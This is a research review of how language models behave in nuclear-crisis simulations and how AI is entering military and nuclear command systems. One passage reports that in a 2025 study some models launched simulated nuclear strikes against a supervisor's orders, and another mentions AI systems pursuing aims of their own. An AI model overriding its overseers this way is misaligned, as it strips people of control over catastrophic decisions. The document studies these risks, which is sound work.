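The share of escalation answers that recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models. Picking at random would have produced a share of 40 per cent. Nearly all these recommendations were for threats. Every model recommended nuclear use in less than 2 per cent of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never recommended it.

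The models' answers depended heavily on which state they were advising. On average, they chose a nuclear option in 31 per cent of answers for North Korea, 20 per cent for Pakistan and 10 per cent for the United States. These differences may reflect the states' doctrines rather than bias. Pakistan, for example, threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack. The added sentences about survival and nuclear strikes had a smaller effect, raising the rate by at most 8 percentage points.

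The models gave the same answer all five times on only 43 per cent of escalation prompts, ranging from 25 per cent for DeepSeek to 72 per cent for Gemini. Even a fairly consistent model could produce this result. If it gave its most common answer 84.5 per cent of the time on every prompt, all five answers would match about 43 per cent of the time.

But in that case at least four of the five answers would have matched on about 83 per cent of prompts, rather than the observed 67 per cent. The models therefore seem to have answered only some prompts consistently. For 24 per cent of prompts, a model recommended a nuclear option in some answers and a non-nuclear one in others.

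This instability also appears when models write their own responses, so multiple choice is not its cause. In *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) asked models to respond in their own words to a crisis involving three countries. The responses changed when the researchers reworded the prompt or repeated it unchanged.

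The language of the prompt can matter even more. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) ran each model 30 times in each of four languages and three scenarios (desperate, balanced and dominant). In the balanced scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched nuclear weapons in 93 per cent of runs in English and 17 per cent in Japanese. Five other models launched in nearly every run, whatever the language.

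### Why the studies disagree

GPT-5.2 took part in three of these studies, with very different results.

| Study | What the figure counts | Result for GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Payne, games without a deadline | Games in which it reached tactical nuclear use or above | 17% |
| Payne, games with a deadline | Games in which it reached tactical nuclear use or above | 100% |
| Jensen and colleagues | Answers that recommended nuclear use | under 2% |
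| Touchent | Runs in which it launched nuclear weapons | 93–100%, depending on scenario and language |

Part of the gap between Payne and the benchmark arises because Payne counts games while the benchmark counts single answers, and each game gives the players many chances to use a nuclear weapon. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, with two choices per turn. If each of 31 choices had a 2 per cent chance of being a nuclear strike, independently of the others, 47 per cent of games would contain at least one strike.

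Payne's data can also be counted by choice. The models made about 658 choices, and 28 of those made before the last turn of each game were at the level of tactical nuclear use or above. Even if both sides had gone that far on the last turn of every game, the total would be at most 70, or 11 per cent of choices. The same tournament can therefore produce a figure of 95 per cent or one no higher than 11 per cent, depending on what is counted.

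The results still differ after this correction. At least 41 per cent of the choices in Payne's games were nuclear signals or something stronger, compared with 8 to 23 per cent for nuclear threats and use in the benchmark. Payne's category is broader, since it includes merely announcing that nuclear weapons are under consideration. But his players also faced an opponent who escalated in turn, and they gained territory by escalating further. The benchmark involved a single recommendation and no points.

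Neither design is close to how leaders would use a model. Payne's approach is more realistic in having a series of moves, but a real crisis has no points system to decide a winner. The benchmark left out options that advisers often suggest, such as a private message to the rival, a talk with allies or a request for more information. When Jensen and colleagues added "none of the above" to a sample of the escalation questions, models chose it 12 times out of 64. Across all topics, models that rejected the listed options proposed 40 alternatives. Most of these combined the listed options or attached conditions to them, such as diplomacy backed by pressure, and only one had a nuclear element.

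### Making a model less escalatory

If small changes to a prompt can make a model more aggressive, other changes might make it less aggressive. Elbaum and Panter (2025) tested this in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* by repeating Rivera and colleagues' scenario without an initial incident, using a small model called Mistral-7B. They tried two methods that need no technical training: lowering the model's temperature, a setting that controls how often it picks less likely words, and adding a few dozen words to its instructions.

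| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1) | 6.37 | |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Short summary of research on escalation | about 5.9 | 8% |
| Instruction to weigh its goals against the risk of provoking others | 4.61 | 28% |
| Instruction to think about de-escalation before acting | 2.76 | 57% |

When told to look for a way to de-escalate, the model stopped using nuclear weapons. Tension still grew over the 14 days, but the score on the last day was 6.5 instead of 11.1. Telling the model what scholars know about escalation had much less effect.

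Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Their results do show that an alarming rate of escalation in one simulation is not a fixed property of a model. But the results come from a single small model, and the study did not measure whether the countries achieved their aims, so a country that gave its neighbours everything they wanted would have scored very well. The method is also easy enough that it could presumably increase escalation if an official told the model to show resolve.

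Lowering a model's temperature makes its answers more consistent, which helps only if its usual answer is a good one. Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation questions in the benchmark, but it also recommended nuclear use most often.

### From simulated leaders to real advisers

Newer models have replaced most of those in these studies, so the exact rates are out of date. Behaviour can change a lot between generations. In Rivera and colleagues' simulations, GPT-3.5 was one of the most escalatory models, while its successor, GPT-4, was one of the least.

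Newer models do not reliably escalate less, though. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a 2025 study in which Xu and colleagues tested 12 models newer than those in Rivera's study. In simulations, some launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders, and better reasoning did not prevent this. In Touchent's study, Claude Opus 4.6 launched in 90 per cent of English runs of the desperate scenario and in none of the balanced or dominant ones.

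A more basic objection is that no government plans to let a language model decide on nuclear use. According to Jensen and colleagues, seven nuclear-armed states, including Russia, India and Pakistan, have said in some form that humans will stay in control. A simulation in which models act as leaders is therefore a poor forecast of how a nuclear war would start. It is more useful as a warning about the advice models could give, since armed forces already use them in planning.

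One danger is that a model may give different advice when asked the same question again. Suppose it recommends a nuclear threat one time in five. An official who asks once will probably not get that recommendation, but if ten offices ask separately, there is an 89 per cent chance that at least one will. That office may pass the recommendation on without knowing that the model usually gives a different answer. An official who already favours a threat could also keep asking until the model recommends one.

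Leaders have always received conflicting advice and been able to look for an adviser who agreed with them. The familiar remedy is to ask several times and report how much the answers vary, which is cheaper with a model than with human experts. By the tests used here, unstable advice is an existing risk that language models worsen, and good staff work could reduce it.

A bias shared by both sides would be harder to deal with. The same model could mislead two rivals that described a crisis to it in similar terms. If both followed its mistaken advice to raise their nuclear alert, each would see the other preparing to fire and might take this as confirmation that the advice was right. One side's error would then make the other's more likely, which would change how escalation works.

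Payne's games in which each model played itself show that a shared tendency can either escalate a crisis or restrain it. When Claude played itself, the game reached nuclear use on the fourth turn and ended on the seventh. When GPT-5.2 played itself, the game lasted all 40 turns, and neither side went beyond nuclear signalling. These were single games with different scenarios, so they only illustrate the possibility.

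The United States and China are unlikely to rely on the same model, and in the benchmark, 27 of the 28 pairs of models differed significantly on escalation. Different models might still share some blind spots because they were trained on many of the same texts. Rivera and colleagues suggest that the models they tested escalated partly because scholars of international relations write more about how conflicts escalate than about how they calm down, but nobody has tested this yet. But Touchent's results suggest that even the same model could advise two governments differently if they used different languages.

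Models may also lack people's reluctance to use nuclear weapons. No state has used one in war since 1945, and many scholars attribute this partly to a nuclear taboo, a norm that treats any use as unacceptable. In Payne's games, the models discussed tactical strikes as ordinary tools and usually rejected only all-out war. GPT-5.2 was more careful than the others and tried to confine its strikes to military targets. Payne suggests that the models may lack the fear that held leaders back in 1962, but also that the human taboo may be weaker than it looks, because no crisis has yet put enough pressure on leaders to break it.

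In the benchmark, by contrast, models almost never recommended nuclear use. They recommended nuclear threats much more readily, and Jensen and colleagues worry that tools that recommend such threats could make them seem normal. Some teams in Schneider and colleagues' wargame used nuclear weapons, so people's reluctance has limits too. None of these studies gave experts and models the same nuclear scenario, so it is unclear whether the models are less reluctant than people. Jensen and colleagues recommend putting their questions to experts, which would test this directly.

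If the models are less reluctant to use nuclear weapons, leaders' own reluctance could still restrain them. The risk would be greater earlier, when staff decide which options a leader sees. A model that regularly suggested extreme nuclear options could make smaller ones look moderate, as the larger strike did in the survey experiments about a war with Iran.

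## AI in recent wars and in nuclear command systems

Armed forces have used AI in several recent wars in which at least one side had nuclear weapons. The nuclear-armed governments in these wars faced real consequences, unlike players in a simulation. But outsiders can seldom check what the software did, because most accounts come from the armies and agencies that used it.

### Drones against Russian radars and bombers

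In late May 2024, Ukrainian drones attacked radar stations at Armavir and Orsk in southern Russia. Both stations were part of Russia's strategic early-warning system (Acton, *The United States Should Not Further Loosen Its Prohibition*, 2024). Satellite images showed damage to at least one radar at Armavir, but none to the radar at Orsk (Liang, *Ukraine Strikes Russian Early-Warning Radars*, 2024). Liang does not mention any use of AI.

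The attacks closely resembled a scenario Acton had described, in which a conventional strike blinds part of a nuclear warning system. Ukrainian officials said the radars tracked their drones and missiles, but Acton doubted this claim. By his calculations, the curvature of the earth limited the Armavir radar to detecting ballistic missiles aimed at a narrow part of southern Ukraine that includes Crimea. Ukraine had begun firing American missiles at Crimea the month before, so it may have had a military reason to attack Armavir. A military reason for attacking Orsk is much harder to find, because the radar there covers the Middle East and western China.

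The United States told Ukraine that it was concerned about strikes on Russian nuclear radar stations, according to Anchorage Daily News' *U.S. concerned about Ukraine strikes on Russian nuclear radar stations* (2024). Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, warned of an "asymmetrical response". The strikes did not lead to nuclear escalation, perhaps because Ukraine has no nuclear weapons and could not exploit a gap in Russia's early warning. They would have been more frightening if Russian leaders had believed that the United States was preparing to attack. One Russian senator did speculate that Washington had known about the strikes or even directed them.

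A year later, on 1 June 2025, Ukraine attacked part of Russia's nuclear force itself. In Operation Spider's Web, its security service (the SBU) launched small drones from trucks near Russian airbases. Many of the aircraft the drones hit were bombers that can carry nuclear weapons.

Estimates of the damage vary. Janes' *Operation Spiderweb* (2025) relies on videos and satellite images. StratNews Global's *Russia To Repair Warplanes Hit In Ukrainian Drone Strikes* gives the American and Russian accounts, and CSIS's *Ukraine's Drone Swarms Are Destroying Russian Nuclear Bombers. What Happens Now?* gives the Ukrainian one.

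| Who made the estimate | Aircraft hit | Aircraft destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian government sources | 41 | at least 13 |
| US officials | up to 20 | about 10 |
| Janes | 14, possibly 22 | 12 |
| Russia's deputy foreign minister | some | none |

The SBU said that some drones lost their signal, used AI to continue along a planned route, and detonated automatically on reaching their targets. *Inside Ukraine's AI Drone Strike That Cost Russia $7 Billion*, from the Ukrainian outlet United24 Media, adds that developers used a museum's collection of bombers to train the software to recognise aircraft. The CSIS analysts accept that drones located and struck targets independently. Footage shows a common autopilot program that can fly a drone to preset points, but Janes thinks human operators probably took over near the target.

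An autopilot of this kind doesn't need machine learning. Even if the SBU's account is accurate, AI was a backup for drones that had lost contact. The attack depended much more on 18 months of planning, smuggling 117 drones into Russia, and bombers being parked in the open. It would probably have succeeded without AI, perhaps with fewer hits, so it is poor evidence of a new risk.

The attack could have justified nuclear retaliation under Russia's doctrine, which covers attacks on important military infrastructure if the damage would disrupt a nuclear response. President Vladimir Putin told Donald Trump that he would "have to respond", according to Axios' *Putin tells Trump he'll hit Ukraine back for surprise drone attack* (2025). EurAsian Times reported that Russia then carried out a conventional strike that at first looked routine in scale. In the days after the attack, CSIS found no public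 sign of a change in Russia's nuclear posture.

*Ukraine's Drone Attack on Russia's Strategic Aviation Has Broader Implications* (Starchak, 2025) attributes this restraint to how Russia uses its bombers. The bombers have fired conventional missiles in Syria and Ukraine, which has made them ordinary military targets, and they make up only 12–13 per cent of Russia's strategic delivery vehicles. In Meduza's *Untangling Operation Spiderweb* (2025), Pavel Podvig likewise says that Russia's deterrent is based on land- and submarine-based missiles and that bombers serve mainly to demonstrate power. An attack on aircraft that regularly bomb Ukraine is therefore weak evidence that anyone is preparing a nuclear strike.

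Starchak concludes that such attacks will not provoke a nuclear response in a local conventional war, but this is a broad conclusion to draw from attacks on bombers. Gough (2025) warns in *Beyond borders, Below Thresholds* that Ukraine might wrongly infer that it can also strike missile bases or submarine ports, which matter far more to Russia's ability to retaliate. Gough also thinks the danger could have been much greater if the attack had killed many civilians in Moscow or a member of Putin's inner circle.

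Russia's reaction seems to depend more on whom it blames than on how the weapons find their targets. Russia issued unremarkable statements after Ukraine destroyed bombers with its own drones in 2023, but launched a nuclear-capable missile at Ukraine after Ukraine fired Western missiles at conventional targets in Russia in November 2024.

The restraint may have encouraged further attacks on nuclear forces. Foreign Affairs' *The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence* points out that Moscow had long insisted that a conventional attack on its strategic forces could provoke a nuclear response, and that Ukraine attacked them anyway. Other states may now take such warnings less seriously, even when they are sincere.

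### India and Pakistan in May 2025

The fighting between India and Pakistan is a more direct test, because both have nuclear weapons. After an attack killed 26 people in Indian-administered Kashmir, India struck nine sites in Pakistan on 7 May 2025. The two countries then exchanged missile, drone and artillery attacks until a ceasefire on 10 May. The political scientist Christopher Clary, who reconstructed the fighting in the Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025), warned that false claims on both sides had made the evidence unusually poor.

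Most of what is known about AI in this conflict comes from an Indian general, Rajiv Kumar Sahni, who spoke to journalists five months later. Rediff's *How AI Led the Charge in Op Sindoor* (2025) reports that the army used about 23 applications to build a common picture of the fighting. AI combined data from different sensors, assessed threats and summarised the events of the previous three hours. One model, trained on 26 years of data, identified Pakistani sensors and the units they belonged to. Sahni said humans stayed involved in decisions throughout.

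Sahni also said that the model was more than 90 per cent accurate. The Tribune's *AI enables 94 per cent accuracy in targeting enemy assets* gives a similar figure. Sahni used to run the directorate that built some of these tools, so he had reason to present them favourably, and the percentages mean little unless we know what the army counted as an error. A model that was right 94 per cent of the time would misidentify six units in 100, and the consequences could be serious if one of the six had a nuclear role. India could also use the model either to avoid nuclear units or to find them.

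The strikes came closest to Pakistan's nuclear forces on the night of 9–10 May, when India hit at least 11 sites. One was Nur Khan, an airbase near the capital. It is in the same military district as the division responsible for nuclear planning, but more than a kilometre from that division's offices. Rumours that India had also bombed a nuclear storage site at Kirana Hills were based on false reports of radiation leaks and on video of uncertain origin. The Indian Air Force denied the rumours.

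Kimball nevertheless gives this conflict as an example of an attack on nuclear-related infrastructure. Whether it was one depends largely on what counts as "nuclear-related". Clary looked for strikes on storage sites and planning offices and found no good evidence of any, but Kristensen and Korda say that some of the bases India struck probably have nuclear missions. Nothing in the public record shows that AI chose the targets.

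India also fired BrahMos cruise missiles, which India says are conventional but Pakistan believes can carry nuclear warheads. Pakistan did not treat them as a nuclear attack, but on 10 May its officials told journalists that the prime minister had called a meeting of the authority that oversees the nuclear arsenal. A Reuters report in BusinessWorld describes this as a sign of how far the crisis had escalated and possibly an indirect call for mediation. A Pakistani minister later denied any cause for alarm.

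On 9 May, before that announcement, American officials received intelligence that alarmed them. They have not described it publicly, but Clary suggests that they may have seen Pakistan preparing ballistic missiles or changing the readiness of its nuclear weapons. Until the intelligence becomes public, nobody outside these governments can know how close the crisis came to nuclear use.

For *Unpacking the May 2025 India-Pakistan Crisis*, McClafferty (2026) interviewed 30 experts and former diplomats and military personnel from both countries. McClafferty concludes that both sides saw little incentive to use nuclear weapons first and thought they could control escalation. This confidence led them to take more risks with conventional weapons. Diplomacy by the United States and others helped end the fighting, as did a hotline between military commanders and each government's freedom to declare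 victory. The interviews are good evidence of how specialists in each country understood the crisis afterwards, but weaker evidence of what leaders believed at the time.

Each side still misread the other. India described its drone strikes of 8 May as a response to Pakistani drones the night before. Pakistan publicly denied sending any, so many Pakistanis saw the Indian strikes as fresh aggression. India's attacks on air-defence radars also made Pakistan more vulnerable to later air strikes, whatever India meant to signal. If AI makes such attacks cheaper or more accurate, it could worsen these existing risks, but nobody has shown how much difference AI made in 2025.

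### The war with Iran

The United States' use of AI in its 2026 war with Iran is more firmly confirmed. The analysts Paul Scharre and Michael Depp write in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (War on the Rocks, 2026) that AI supported intelligence analysis and planning. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* goes further, crediting AI-powered intelligence with helping the United States and Israel kill Iran's supreme leader and many of its senior commanders. The general use of AI is well established, but how much it helped to find any particular target is much less clear.

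Iran had no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate, and the United States and Israel could do enormous damage without using theirs. The war therefore shows little about how a nuclear-armed state would respond to the same kind of attack. But it suggests that such a state might fear a rival could find and kill its leaders in the first hours of a war. A government with that fear has a reason to let others order retaliation or to automate part of the process, as the Soviet Union did with Perimeter.

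In the best-documented dangerous incident involving two nuclear-armed states, a false report produced by AI led US forces to plan a conventional operation against a Chinese ship. Human analysts have also produced false reports, so this type of failure predates AI.

The New Republic's article also describes growing interest in using AI for "left of launch" operations, which aim to stop a missile before it takes off. Software might predict that a rival is about to fire and suggest which equipment to disable. Such a system could prevent an attack, but a wrong prediction might lead the United States to start a war.

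### What is known about AI in nuclear command

The United States publishes far more about its nuclear command systems than other nuclear-armed states do. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026) describes the main uses of AI under consideration. AI could help warning systems distinguish missiles from space debris or reflected sunlight, which caused a Soviet satellite's false alarm in 1983. It could also find new routes for messages when an attack damages communications, and simulate how an opponent might react to an American move. The US Missile Defense Agency has already experimented with algorithms that pick out missile trajectories in cluttered data.

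Much current work on military AI is in conventional forces. One large programme uses AI to connect sensors, weapons and command posts across the armed services. Its tools would also be useful for nuclear operations, which is one way AI could enter nuclear command without anyone separately deciding to put it there. According to Scharre and Depp, AI for nuclear operations is currently a lower priority than other military uses, though work continues in areas such as cybersecurity for nuclear command.

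Interest is growing, however. In March 2026, US Strategic Command, which operates the country's nuclear forces, invited companies and universities to help develop technology for nuclear command (Defense Daily's *STRATCOM Wants Innovation Alliance To Advance NC3 Technologies*). Its commander, Admiral Richard Correll, has warned that opponents may use AI to speed up cyberattacks and targeting, leaving less time for decisions (Eurasia Review's *USSTRATCOM Commander*).

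Hays finds that the U.S. government has never explicitly decided to bring AI into the most critical steps of nuclear decision-making. Many possible uses fall between maintenance software, which few people object to, and automatic launch, which almost everyone rejects. For example, software that reroutes messages around damaged equipment could accidentally cut off an official who is supposed to take part in the decision. Authority would then shift to someone else, even though no leader had chosen to delegate it.

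In *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, Peters (2026) argues for using AI to predict an opponent's reactions while leaving people to choose targets and actions. In his example, the United States considers a conventional strike on a Chinese naval base. A model estimates a 68 per cent chance of large conventional attacks in return, a 20 per cent chance of no response, a 10 per cent chance of a nuclear strike on Guam and a 2 per cent chance of one on Hawaii.

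A planner could find it useful to have a model estimate that an apparently limited strike carried a 12 per cent chance of nuclear retaliation. Peters thinks it would be irresponsible not to use such models if they predict better than humans can. But there are no past American strikes on Chinese bases to test them against, and the language models in the benchmark by Jensen and colleagues often gave different advice when asked the same question again. Such a precise-looking figure could make a leader too confident that a strike is safe, or too confident that it isn't.

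Much less is public about Russia. The clearest examples of automation are Perimeter, which long predates modern AI, and the autonomous torpedo Poseidon. Starchak notes that Russia has few warning satellites and no radars outside its territory, which makes it hard to get bombers into the air before an attack arrives. Better software might help Russia use its limited data, but with fewer independent sensors, Russia would also have fewer ways to catch the software's mistakes. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, two former US officials discuss why Russia needs an automated chain of command more than the United States does.

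Even less is known about China's systems. Its military is developing early-warning systems and investing in AI, but there is no public account of how far it has combined the two. The American, Chinese and Russian militaries are competing in AI. Kimball writes that all three are racing to put it into nuclear command, but there is little evidence that AI has reached the most sensitive Russian and Chinese nuclear systems.

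### What pledges of human control leave out

In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The table compares their statement with other commitments.

| Commitment | What it promises | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| United States and China, 2024 | Human control of the decision to use nuclear weapons | AI that shapes the information behind the decision |
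| France, the United Kingdom and the United States, 2022; repeated by US Strategic Command, 2025 | Human involvement in all actions critical to informing and carrying out a decision on nuclear use | Which actions are critical |
| US defence authorisation act for 2025 | AI should not weaken nuclear safeguards, including the need for human action to carry out an order | Warnings and advice that reach the president before the order |

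The American promise is broader than the joint one with China because it also covers "informing" a decision. But it may be hard to tell which information is critical, especially if nuclear planners do not know that AI produced some of it.

In 2025, SIPRI counted just over half of the nine nuclear-armed states as having made such promises, while Jensen and colleagues later counted seven. These promises are political statements, and Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, points out that governments have made no formal commitment to renounce AI launch decisions. Kimball adds that there are no agreed definitions and no way to hold a state to its word.

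The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* warns that a president might make the final decision but have so little time, and rely so heavily on AI assessments, that human control would mean very little. Nuclear-armed states' promises of human control also don't cover attackers without nuclear weapons. Ukraine could have used fully autonomous drones against Russian bombers without any nuclear-armed state breaking its promise.

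The statements make it harder for a government to defend an automatic launch system, and they give American and Chinese officials a starting point for more detailed talks. But they mainly address the use of AI that governments find easiest to reject.

### Signs that states are changing their nuclear forces

Russia revised its nuclear doctrine in November 2024, as Western missiles and Ukrainian drones were reaching deeper into its territory. The new text lists drones among the weapons whose mass launch towards Russia could justify a nuclear response. It covers drones flown by people as well as autonomous ones, so the change is evidence about drones in general rather than about AI specifically.

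The wording of Russia's nuclear doctrine also shows how hard it is to anticipate new methods of attack. USCC's *The Kremlin's Nuclear Rhetoric Fails to Work* notes that the clause on mass air attacks applies to weapons that cross the Russian border. The drones in Operation Spider's Web crossed the border in pieces or in crates and took off inside Russia. The separate clause on military infrastructure still gave Moscow grounds for a nuclear response, but Moscow did not use nuclear weapons.

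RUSI's *The Evolution of Russian Nuclear Doctrine* examines Russian planners' older worries about missile defences and precise conventional weapons that can strike deep inside Russia. AI may improve both, but they would threaten Russian forces even without AI.

*False Sense of Supremacy* (2023) describes a less direct way for technology to change nuclear policy. According to the paper, new weapons made Russia overconfident before it invaded Ukraine in 2022, and when those weapons failed to bring victory, Russia relied more heavily on nuclear threats. If so, this was a structural effect of emerging technology, including some AI, that worked much less well than leaders expected. However, Russia's political aims and its misjudgement of Ukrainian resistance could also explain the invasion and the threats that followed.

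China's build-up is the largest change in any nuclear arsenal, and SIPRI links it partly to fear of American conventional weapons. China tested another missile over the Pacific in July 2026, but it has not fully explained the build-up, and Perry World House describes continuing uncertainty about its reasons. American missile defence gives China a strong reason to want more warheads, since the defences might intercept some of them. In January 2025, Trump announced a major expansion of those defences, the "Golden Dome".

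Other recent changes can also be explained without AI. France plans a larger arsenal to help protect the rest of Europe. Perry World House attributes the failure to extend or replace New START mainly to the war in Ukraine and American concern about China's build-up. With the treaty gone, Russia could make up for its lost bombers by adding missiles that no inspector would count. Starchak raised this possibility soon after Operation Spider's Web, when Russia had already suspended its participation.

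There is little public evidence that AI has led any state to adopt launch on warning or delegate launch authority. China's move towards higher readiness is the most plausible example, but launch on warning would require early-warning systems and ready missiles with or without AI. A 2022 North Korean law calls for an automatic nuclear strike if an attack endangers the country's command system. The law reflects a fear of losing leaders, which AI-assisted targeting could strengthen, but North Korea adopted it well before the war with Iran.

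Outsiders might be unable to tell whether better warning software had made American leaders more willing to launch early, because the United States deliberately leaves unclear whether it would retaliate on warning, after the first explosions, or only once an attack had ended. This uncertainty may help to deter an attack.

### Slow organisations and missing evidence

Perry World House argues that the military effects of AI depend more on how well an organisation absorbs a model into its training, doctrine and routine than on what the model can do. Armed forces do this slowly, so governments may have years to agree on rules before AI becomes deeply embedded in nuclear operations. The Pentagon has given nuclear AI limited priority, which supports this view.

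Operation Spider's Web, the Ukrainian drone attack on Russian bombers in June 2025, shows how an organisation's habits can leave its forces exposed. Ukrainian drones had already damaged Russian bombers on the ground in 2022. Russian officials soon began discussing shelters, and in July 2024 the defence minister promised to build them. A few days before the 2025 attack, he was looking at a model of a half-open fabric hangar, which would not have stopped the drones. New START allowed hangars, and Starchak mainly blames the lack of them on inertia and an outdated belief that nobody would dare to attack the bombers.

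Slow adoption gives less protection when different parts of a military adopt AI at different speeds. The offices that supply intelligence to nuclear planners may start using a language model years before nuclear command does. Training can also lag behind the software. The Indian army expected its own large language model to be fully working within six months of Sahni's briefing, which is little time to teach officers when to distrust it.

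Clary counts only three cases of serious, deadly fighting directly between nuclear-armed states: the Soviet–Chinese clashes of 1969, the Kargil conflict of 1999 and the fighting of May 2025. Only the last involved modern AI. One such conflict without nuclear use is almost no evidence of how often others like it would stay conventional.

The recent cases also leave out the most dangerous situations. Neither Ukraine nor Iran had nuclear weapons, and India and Pakistan both believed they could keep their fighting limited. Leaders may have taken these risks because they thought nuclear escalation was unlikely. These cases therefore cannot show how a war would unfold if a nuclear-armed state feared for its survival or believed that AI had exposed its missiles.

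Governments could learn more than outsiders can by reviewing their own classified systems. The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants every nuclear-armed state to conduct regular, independent "fail-safe" reviews of the ways its weapons could be used by mistake or without authorization. Reviewers could identify where AI is used in warning, intelligence and planning, and compare its errors with those of the software or analysts it replaced. This would help distinguish new kinds of failure from old ones, even if the public saw only a summary.

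## Expert judgement and estimates of probability

Outsiders without access to classified systems can assess AI's effect on nuclear risk indirectly. They can ask people who have worked on nuclear weapons or AI what they expect, which produces lists of risks, or build a model from the public record of false alarms, which produces an estimate of probability.

### Interviews with 32 specialists

Shaw, Williams and colleagues (2025) interviewed 32 people for *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies*, a study for the Nuclear Threat Initiative. The interviewees included a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, the director of a nuclear weapons laboratory and James Acton, who developed the theory of entanglement. Two of the interviewees held senior posts at the Initiative, and a third helped to pay for the study. No Russian, Indian or Pakistani institution appears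 in the list of interviewees.

The six questions covered risks, opportunities, how technology might make nuclear use more or less likely, how much attention officials give these issues, what deserves more attention, and what to invest in. They concerned AI combined with other technologies, and none covered whether a danger was new.

The answers therefore can't be divided clearly into new and worsened risks. One of the three main categories, "novel and newly expanded vulnerabilities", combines the two. Another, "new pathways to nuclear weapons use", includes cheap satellites, hypersonic missiles and non-nuclear strikes on nuclear forces, most of which would exist without AI. The third is the spread of nuclear weapons to more states or to terrorists.

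The best candidate for a new risk is an attack on the people who run nuclear forces. Their phones and apps leave records that a foreign government can buy or steal. AI could sort thousands of these people into groups and send each a tailored deception or threat. One interviewee described "digital decimation", an attack prepared over years that would weaken a state's ability to retaliate by 10 per cent or more.

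Spies have long blackmailed soldiers, and the usual protection is to vet staff for doubtful loyalty or judgement. Vetting does little to stop an attacker from deceiving many reliable people at once. Such deception is arguably a new pathway, if pathways count as separate when they need different safeguards. It is less clear that it would lead to nuclear use, since confused crews might fail to launch.

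Several interviewees also worried that an attacker could corrupt what a president sees, leading to "good decisions based on bad information". One pointed out that a polished briefing written by a language model could make a president assume that staff had already weighed the evidence.

Interviewees often named more reliable warning as a benefit. Shaw and colleagues suggest having several different models vote on whether an attack is real, which would help only if the models made different mistakes. Interviewees also hoped for sturdier communications and better verification of arms agreements. A rival could use the sensors that expose a missile crew to confirm that the crew was keeping to a treaty.

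Shaw and colleagues present a range of answers rather than a consensus. They do not say how many interviewees held each view, so readers cannot tell whether three or 30 expected AI to make nuclear war more likely overall.

### A roundtable and a wider report

The Federation of American Scientists, a think tank founded by Manhattan Project scientists, brought more than 60 specialists together in Washington in February 2026. Its account of the meeting, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), divides AI's possible uses in nuclear forces into eight groups: research, monitoring, advice to leaders, planning, communications, maintenance, force management and force direction. Participants thought research was among the less risky uses and that advice to leaders could be extremely risky.

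They also thought many uses could either help or harm. Software that combines early-warning data might cause an accident, for example, while similar software could improve the analysis of intelligence. One panellist defended the slowness of diplomacy through human channels because it gives both sides time to hold back. The group did not agree on whether AI would make the nuclear domain safer or more dangerous, and argued for judging each use separately.

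The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026), a broader report, followed in May and drew on workshops that more than 300 people attended. It comes close to answering SIPRI's question. It concludes that military AI changes the conditions under which existing dynamics unfold and does not introduce entirely new forms of conflict. It also says that AI creates new pathways to instability by linking different areas of warfare. Both statements can be true because a "form of conflict" is a much broader category than a "pathway".

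The report also links the answer to how capable AI becomes. If AI remains a tool that people and institutions control, the main dangers are misread signals, hurried decisions and fighting that spreads from one domain to another. If AI systems begin to pursue aims of their own, a crisis could involve actors that nobody can deter or reassure, which would be a new risk. Some of the disagreement about nuclear risk therefore comes from disagreement about how AI will develop.

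The roundtable and the report count as roughly one body of evidence, because the same organisation produced both and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, funded both.

None of these discussions produced a probability, and the British public's estimates in the Estonia experiment cannot substitute for one. *Out of the Loop Again* cautions that it is debatable whether people are right to expect more mistaken launches from automated systems, and that the answer may change as the technology develops.

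### From false alarms to an annual probability

Engineers use fault trees to estimate the risk of accidents that have never happened. They put the accident at the top and work down through the failures that could cause it. As in the earlier sum of pathways, they multiply the probabilities of failures that must happen together and add the rates of events that could each cause the accident.

Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, applied this method to the United States and Russia. By "inadvertent" they mean a war that begins when one country wrongly believes it is under attack, which is accidental escalation in the terms used here. Their tree has three main routes to a launch:

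1. In calm times, two kinds of sensor seem to confirm an attack, officers pass the warning to the leader, and the leader launches.
2. In a crisis, the same thing happens, or officers cannot explain an alarm from a single kind of sensor before time runs out.
3. Terrorists explode a nuclear weapon or launch a stolen missile, and the victim blames the other country.

A simplified version of the first route shows the arithmetic. The United States had either no serious alarms or two in each year from 1977 to 1983. If Russia's record was similar, as Barrett and colleagues assume, the two countries together had about 1.7 a year. Suppose that one serious alarm in 65 reaches a leader, who launches one time in three:

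1.7 × 1/65 × 1/3 ≈ 0.009 launches per year, or one every 115 years

The last two fractions are the weak part of the calculation. For events that have never happened, Barrett and colleagues assume that every probability was equally plausible at the start. If the event has not occurred in n opportunities, the average estimate is then 1 ÷ (n + 2). At 1.7 alarms a year, 37 years would produce about 63 alarms, which gives 1/65. For the leader's decision they had only one case, from 1995, when Russia's leaders considered whether to respond to a Norwegian scientific rocket. That gives 1/3, a figure that mostly reflects a lack of evidence.

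The second route depends on whether officers can explain an alarm before a leader has to decide. If the leader has w minutes and officers need y minutes on average, the chance that the alarm is still unexplained when time runs out is e^(−w/y). The first row of the table uses the model's most likely values for a crisis, and the next three rows change those values to show what AI might do.

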